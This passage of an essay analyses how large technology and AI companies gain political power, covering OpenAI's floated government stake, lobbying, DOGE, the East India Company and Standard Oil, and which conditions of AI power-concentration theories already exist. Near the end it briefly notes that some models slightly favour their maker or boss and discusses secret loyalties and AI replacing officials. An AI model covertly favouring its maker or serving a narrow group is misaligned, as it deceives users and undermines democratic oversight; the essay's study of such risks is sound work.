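OpenAI's offer fits both views. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated giving government funds 5 percent of each leading AI company. The stakes might be tribute, or they might protect the companies, because a government that owned part of each would lose money whenever it regulated them strictly.

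Control can also change hands. Many of the Russian businessmen who seemed to control their government in the 1990s were obeying it within a decade, after Vladimir Putin's government imprisoned the richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

### Ordinary lobbying with larger sums

The least dramatic explanation is that technology has become a big industry and now lobbies like one. Its leaders want different things and often work against each other. Anthropic and OpenAI's investors funded opposing campaigns, and Amazon fought SpaceX's satellite plan. Anthropic had not followed OpenAI in discussing a government stake as of July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Even Kotkin points out that employees at Meta, Google and Amazon gave almost all their 2026 political donations to Democrats, regardless of their bosses' views.

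This describes the fight over AI rules very well, and it predicts that rich donors will often lose, as they did in November. But rivalry protects the public only where the rivals disagree. Sergey Brin, Larry Page and Peter Thiel all opposed California's wealth tax, and all six companies signed a non-binding White House Accord.

Lobbying also can't account for DOGE. No ordinary lobbyist has had staff inside the Treasury's payment system or decided where an army's communications would work.

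The three explanations fit different cases. Lobbying explains the campaign money, and presidential control explains most of what happened to Anthropic. Próspera is the closest to capture in the original sense, since the company can write many of its own rules. None of the three does much to explain why Palantir and SpaceX became so hard to replace. Both sold working products to agencies that had failed to build their own or had no good alternative.

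### The East India Company and Standard Oil

Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army. Parliament took 85 years to bring the company fully under state control. It began in 1773, when it imposed some oversight in return for a public loan that the company needed after a financial crisis the year before. A 1784 law put a government board in charge of the company's political decisions. Parliament ended the company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and the Crown took over its territory and armies in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India.

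Many members of Parliament held the company's stock, so they had a strong reason to keep serving its interests. But the company's charter expired every 20 years, and its directors had to ask Parliament for a new one, which helped Parliament check the company's power. Modern contracts expire too, but that helps only if the government has an alternative supplier. ICE, for example, put a time limit on its 2019 Palantir order and then bought from Palantir again.

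When the Crown replaced the East India Company as India's ruler, it kept most of the company's institutions, and Indians still had no vote. Putting a powerful company under the government's command doesn't by itself make anyone else freer, which is relevant to proposals for a single national AI project.

Courts dealt with Standard Oil faster. Ohio's highest court ordered the company's Ohio branch out of the trust in 1892, but the owners had regrouped under a New Jersey company by 1899. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the business into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller kept his shares in the pieces and grew richer as their prices rose. The breakup reduced the company's control of the market but did not limit Rockefeller's fortune or whatever political use he could make of it.

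A similar order could separate Starlink from X and Grok so that a dispute over one didn't spread to the others, but it wouldn't create a second crew capsule.

### Which conditions of the AI theories already exist

Several of the conditions that worry Forethought and 80,000 Hours already exist and don't depend on advanced AI. Agencies combine personal records from many sources, and some agencies rely on one supplier. Nobody can outvote Musk at SpaceX. The Pentagon has shown that it will punish an AI supplier for insisting on limits, and the remaining suppliers have mostly accepted the executive branch's interpretation of what is lawful.

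Other conditions are partly present:

- **Exclusive access.** Anthropic kept its Mythos model to a short list of users at first, but competitors are usually only weeks or months behind.
- **Loyal AI.** Some models favour their maker or their boss slightly without instructions to do so. Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate secret loyalty in a major model.
- **AI in place of officials.** The military uses Claude and Maven to help pick targets, and ICE uses software to help pick addresses, but people still give the orders and carry them out.
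- **A head of state allied with company heads.** Trump has bargained with several of them and helped one back into his job. They are rivals, and the arrangements have broken down repeatedly.

The most important conditions are absent. No army could replace its soldiers with machines, no company or country is steadily widening its lead over the rest, and governments still depend largely on taxes from people's work. American voters have just taken control of Congress from the president's party, which they could not have done under the kind of rule these theories describe.

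DOGE comes closest to testing whether people can still restrain the powerful by refusing to cooperate, and the result is mixed. The officials who resisted it at the Treasury and USAID were soon out of their posts. DOGE didn't need AI to get past them, since their colleagues were willing to carry on without them. But the government had to ask nearly all the nuclear weapons staff it had dismissed to come back, because nobody else could do the work.
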